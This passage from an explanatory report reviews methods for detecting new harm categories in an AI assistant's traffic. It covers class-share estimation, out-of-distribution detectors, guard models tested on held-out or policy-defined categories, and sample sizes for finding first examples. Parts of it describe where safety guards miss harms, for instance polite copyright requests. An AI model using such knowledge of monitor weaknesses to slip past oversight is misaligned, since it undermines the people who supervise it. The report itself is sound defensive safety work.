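The way out is to find a group of inputs, A, that the new class never produces. The new class can only dilute this group, so

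ν = 1 − p_target(A) / p_known(A)

If everyday questions make up 20% of known requests, and no request for the new harm looks like an everyday question, then a fall in everyday questions to 19.6% of all traffic means that 2% of traffic is new.

With several known classes, the analyst also has to work out their current proportions. Garg and colleagues prove that either of two conditions makes all the class proportions identifiable. Separability requires that the new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and that the known classes differ enough from one another. Strong positivity allows some overlap but requires each known class to have some inputs that no other class, old or new, produces.

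Their method, PULSE, works in three steps:

1. Estimate the relative shares of the known classes in the new traffic, and resample the old data to match.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled old data from the new traffic.
3. Take the items that this classifier considers most typical of the old data, and compare how common they are in the old data and in the new traffic. If nearly all of them belong to known classes, the ratio gives ν, as in the example.

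On seven datasets, including photographs, newsgroup posts and images of skin diseases, the average error in ν ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The new class made up 22% to 64% of the target data in these tests. Harmful requests of all kinds make up 0.5% of the biology assistant's requests, so even the smallest of these errors would be larger than their combined share.

Sampling error alone rules out the everyday-questions calculation for rare harms. If the new kind of harm made up 1 request in 100,000, the company would need about 360 billion requests for the fall in the share of everyday questions to equal three standard errors. It would need far fewer if group A covered nearly all known requests, but if it could find such a group, it could already separate the new harm from everything else.

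The formula also gives false results when traffic changes in ordinary ways. If a new university signs up and its biologists lower the share of everyday questions to 19.6%, the formula gives a share of 2% for a new class that doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues object that separability is hard to enforce in practice and fails even for bell curves, which always overlap. They instead assume that the log of the ratio of any two classes' densities is linear in features chosen in advance. This assumption makes ν identifiable even when the classes overlap. In simulations where the assumption held and 40% of items were new, their estimate of ν had a typical error of 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE.

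On real data about mobile phones, where the new class's true share was again 40%, Liu and colleagues' estimate was 41.4% and PULSE's was slightly closer, at 38.8%. But PULSE did much worse on the known classes, estimating one at 36.8% when its true share was 20%. The linear assumption is hard to check for a class that nobody has examples of. Liu and colleagues also leave data with very many features, such as text embeddings, mostly to future work.

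Both methods estimate how much traffic is new, not how much is harmful, so questions about a recently invented laboratory technique would count towards ν even if they were harmless.

### Unusual requests are not always harmful

Out-of-distribution detectors score each item by how little it resembles the data a model was trained on. A detector can help operators find new harms even if it flags too many harmless requests to be used for blocking. Suppose a new harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 requests, and a detector flags 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 6,250 flagged requests for each harmful one they found, compared with about 100,000 if they sampled at random.

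In a specialised field, most of this advantage can disappear. A detector that learned what is normal from general chat might flag 70% of biologists' harmless questions, and reviewers would then read 87,500 requests for each harmful one they found. Using the assistant's own harmless traffic as the reference helps only partly, because specialists working on rare organisms or new techniques will always ask things nobody has asked before.

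Harmful requests can also look ordinary. A request for the full text of a recent novel closely resembles a request for a summary of it.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector that developers can fit without labels, and a way to recalibrate it with a small labelled sample. The sample contains harmful inputs, familiar harmless inputs and, as a separate group, harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds. Recalibration adjusts scores separately within each cluster of similar inputs, so it can also change how inputs rank against each other. The biology company could use this method for unusual but harmless virology questions, but not for a harm of which it has no labelled examples.

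### Guards tested on categories they had not seen

A guard may still recognise a new harm if it resembles old ones. To test this, Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, picked four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts. They trained one version of their guard on the whole collection and another without any examples from these topics. The F1 scores on each topic were:

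| Topic | In the training data | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The scores are consistent with test sets that contain only harmful prompts. If so, precision is always 100%, and the detection rate for copyright fell from about 77% to about 45%. These rates match 24 and 14 detections out of 31 prompts, and with a sample that small, the size of the drop is uncertain.

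Results for three of the four topics barely changed, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. A second topic about misinformation stayed in the training data. Violence and fraud also share a lot of vocabulary with other harms, whereas requests that violate copyright are often polite and mention nothing dangerous. The training and test prompts came from one collection, and Fomin's results suggest that a new source of prompts would lower accuracy further. A new harm in biology could easily be more like copyright than violence, especially if it uses the same technical language as legitimate research.

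A guard could also help by reporting that an item is harmful but fits none of its categories. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard for text and images to do this. During training they randomly deleted categories from the policy in the guard's instructions, and rewarded the guard for noticing when the right category was missing and for suggesting a name for it. In the test, they deleted half of the categories and asked whether each unsafe item fitted any that remained. Across seven sets of items, the F1 scores were:

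| Model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 43.2% |

The general-purpose models tended to assign items from deleted categories to one of the remaining ones. ProGuard did better, but a model that always answered "none of these" would score 66.7% if half of the items belonged to deleted categories. ProGuard's advantage may therefore come partly from giving that answer more often. The category names it generated were usually poor matches, with average scores between 6 and 33 out of 100.

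Yu and colleagues removed the categories only from the policy text, so the models had probably seen plenty of examples of every supposedly new harm in training. The test therefore measures how well the models follow an incomplete list. It provides little evidence about how they would handle harms that nobody has thought of.

### Guards that read the policy

Some newer guards take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can add a rule by writing it into the policy. This suits the company once it has decided to forbid requests that identify volunteers. How well it works depends on how closely the new rule resembles the rules the guard was trained on.

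*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which the games company Roblox built to work with categories absent from its training. On a benchmark based on Roblox's own policy, it had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 15.1% for WildGuard and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. But part of its training data came from language models that were given Roblox's policy and wrote examples of violations. Without this synthetic data, its F1 fell to 20.3%. Flagging everything would have scored 47%, because about 31% of the benchmark's examples are violations.

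The 79.6% result is therefore good evidence that generating training examples from a new policy works, and the biology company could do the same. It doesn't show that a guard can apply an unfamiliar policy just by reading it.

*Shieldstral* (2026) has a better test of that ability. Its guard answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether the text promotes violence. The developers wrote a separate set of 52 narrow categories for testing and used different language models to generate the examples. Many examples contained a harm closely related to the one in the question, such as a kidnapping when the question was about physical violence. The guard's F1 was 91.3%. But the test categories included familiar harms, so the result may not carry over to a rule about genetic data.

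These F1 scores don't show whether a guard stays calibrated under a new policy. It may not, because the wording of a rule doesn't indicate how often users will break it. Shieldstral's developers repeated the "yes" examples in training to offset the larger number of "no" examples. If this made the two equally common, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.9 would mean a 4% chance of harm where 0.5% of requests are harmful, and a 0.009% chance where 1 in 100,000 is. The guard might still rank requests well, but the operator would have to estimate the base rate before using its scores as probabilities.

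Some evidence exists on calibration under changing policies, all of it from benchmark data. Kang and colleagues left probability-based measures out of their comparison of 19 guards, partly because they saw no clear evidence that the guards' probabilities were calibrated. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration error for a model that reads the policy. The model trained on pairs of policies that differed only in how strict one category was, so that it learned to score the same response as less safe under the stricter version. Calibration was worse without this training. The model's F1 was 94.6% on one benchmark of configurable policies and 75.8% on another, so its accuracy depends heavily on the policies in the test.

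*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.1% to 1.4% after adapting three existing guards to an operator's policy. The method trains small models, called probes, to predict whether a guard's verdict is right under that policy, and reverses the verdict when it is probably wrong. The probes need labels made under the new policy, so an operator who has only written a new rule shouldn't expect an error this low. These studies also don't measure calibration on live traffic in a specialised field after a new rule, so the biology company would have to measure that itself.

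### Finding the first examples

A company can't label examples of a new harm until it finds some. If the harm makes up a share q of traffic, the chance that n random requests include at least one example is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance, the company needs

n ≈ 3 / q

Finding the genetic-data requests, which occur at a rate of 200 per 100,000, would take about 1,500 random draws. Finding a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 requests would take about 300,000. At 1,000 labels a day, that search would last 300 days, and an assistant that receives 100,000 requests a day would get roughly 300 of the harmful ones in that time. If reviewers recognised the harm only half the time, the search would take twice as long. Finding nothing in 300,000 draws would show only that the harm is probably rarer than 1 in 100,000.

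The company can still estimate how much it hasn't seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. An analyst sorts a random sample of n items into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once:

share of unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen once) / n

If we remove one item from the sample, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind. The share of such items therefore estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind.

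Suppose the company sorts 200 randomly sampled harmful requests into kinds of harm and finds four kinds that appear only once. It would then estimate that 2% of harmful requests, or about 1 in 10,000 of all requests, belong to kinds it hasn't seen. Because so few kinds appear only once, the true share of harmful requests could be from almost zero to about 5%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides harm into kinds, and it leaves out any harm that reviewers fail to recognise. The company's existing labels wouldn't work for this estimate, because nearly all of its harmful examples came from requests that the guard had flagged. A kind of harm that the guard always misses would almost never appear among them.

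User reports can reveal a new harm much faster than random sampling when the harm has a victim who sees it, as harassment does. They work less well for a biology assistant, where the person who receives the harmful answer usually wanted it. Reports may still come from a volunteer whose identity has leaked or from a university investigating one of its own accounts. Nobody knows what share of cases gets reported, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate the base rate, but one report is enough to start a search.

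Experts can also try to misuse the assistant themselves (red-teaming). A geneticist might think of using it to identify volunteers before any user does. Their examples are useful for writing the policy, training the guard and testing whether it detects this kind of harm, but they don't show how common the harm is. Red-teaming can also leave some harms with few examples. Roblox's benchmark came from internal red-teaming, and three policy experts labelled each example, but 7 of its 22 violation categories have five examples or fewer.

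Once the company has one example, it can search its logs for similar requests. Suppose three days of traffic contain three requests for the rare harm, and two of them are among the 2,000 requests most similar to the example. Reviewers who read those 2,000 would find one harmful request per 1,000 read, compared with one per 100,000 with random sampling. The search gives only a minimum count, since it can miss requests that ask for the same thing in different words. To estimate the total, the company also has to label a random sample of the remaining requests and weight those labels as before.

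A 5% limit on misses for this kind of harm requires at least 19 examples, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 1.9 million draws. The examples should also be representative of real requests, and those from red-teaming or a similarity search may not be. Until the company has enough representative examples, it can send every request that resembles the known ones to a reviewer and report how many harmful requests it has found, without claiming a miss rate.
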